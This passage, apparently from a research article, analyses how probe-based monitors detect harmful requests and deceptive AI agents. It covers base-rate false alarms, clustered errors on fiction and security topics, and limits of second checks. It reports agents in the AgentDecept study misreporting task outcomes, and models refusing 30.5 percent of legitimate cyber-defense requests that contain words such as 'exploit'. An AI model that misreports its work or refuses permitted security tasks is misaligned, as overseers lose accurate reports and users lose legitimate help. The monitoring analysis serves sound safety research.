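Retraining suggests that the fault lay mainly in the probes. Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on some of the matched pairs, and they scored between 0.980 and 0.995 on the rest. But a classifier that used only the words of the requests scored 0.955 after the same training. The pairs must have differed in wording more than their design suggests, and the retrained probes may have learned some of those differences too.

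Broader training data helped even without the matched pairs. Schwarz collected about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories and trained probes on them with methods that adjust for how the model's activity varies, including a whitened difference of means. With thresholds set on other requests from this collection, the probes caught 87 to 97 percent of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13 to 26 percent of the legitimate ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught 56 to 91 percent and flagged 5 to 14 percent. These probes also read different layers and averaged the activity differently, so the broader data may not explain all of the improvement.

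Some requests don't contain enough information for a probe to classify them as harmful or harmless. A security engineer and a criminal could send exactly the same question about a piece of malware, and the right response could depend on whether the sender has permission to test the system.

### When one case in a thousand is real

Even a detector that is good at telling whether a behaviour is present can produce mostly false alarms when that behaviour is rare. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide realistic figures in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning an online order, under pressures that might tempt a person to misreport the outcome. They ran the transcripts through another model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 57 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent.

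Suppose that 1 in 1,000 reports contains such a claim and that the detector checks 100,000 reports. There are then 100 real cases and 99,900 honest reports. The detector catches 57 of the real cases and raises 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

57 / (57 + 1,998) = 2.8 percent

A different threshold doesn't help. The catch rates in the next table are those that Zhang and colleagues measured.

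| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 of 100 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 of 100 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 of 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

The same detector would look excellent on a test set with many lies. One of the agents misreported its work in about a quarter of the tasks. About 90 percent of the alarms would be real at that rate with the same 2 percent threshold. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

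The probe that separated identical denials would have the same problem. If it caught 94 percent of lies and flagged 3 percent of honest answers, and 1 answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3 percent of the answers it flagged would be lies. For half of them to be lies, it would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of honest answers.

Even this example may overstate the detector's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per task but false alarms per turn, and their agents took about 16 turns per task on average. If each turn had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, 28 percent of honest tasks would trigger at least one. False alarms within a task probably cluster, so the real figure should be lower. The measurements are also uncertain because the test contained only 37 tasks with false claims.

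### Why false alarms cluster

The arithmetic assumes that every honest text is equally likely to cause a false alarm. But if a probe has learned a concept that often accompanies deception, its false alarms will occur mostly on honest texts that contain that concept.

Suppose that 5 percent of honest conversations contain the associate and that the probe flags 30 percent of them, along with 0.5 percent of all the others. The overall false-alarm rate is

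0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.02

The overall false alarm rate is still 2 percent, but about three-quarters of the false alarms now come from 5 percent of the conversations. A person who mostly has conversations of this kind would trigger false alarms 15 times as often as the average suggests.

When a model writes dialogue for a fictional character who lies, it produces false statements in a role, much like the examples used to train many deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues found that the generic probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Conversations about deception have the same problem, because a historian who asks about wartime propaganda or a researcher who asks how to detect lies brings up the concept without deceiving anyone.

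In these cases, the probe may be reading the model correctly. A text about a con artist should activate the concept of deception, just as a text about butter may activate bread. But a monitor has to detect whether the model is deceiving its user, not whether the text is about deception. Removing accidental overlap between concepts would not prevent this kind of false alarm. The training examples would have to include honest text about deception, so that the probe learns to ignore the topic.

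Detectors are prone to errors on security work because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary and often study the same programs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models' own refusals, with no probe involved. All 2,390 conversations came from a cyber defense competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without them.

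Clustering also limits the value of a second check. A second detector with the same accuracy as the one in the base-rate example, but with independent errors, would confirm about 32 of the 57 real cases and only 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would then be real. But if both detectors had learned to associate deception with fiction, the second would repeat many of the first one's mistakes and could wrongly confirm an alarm about a novelist's conversation.
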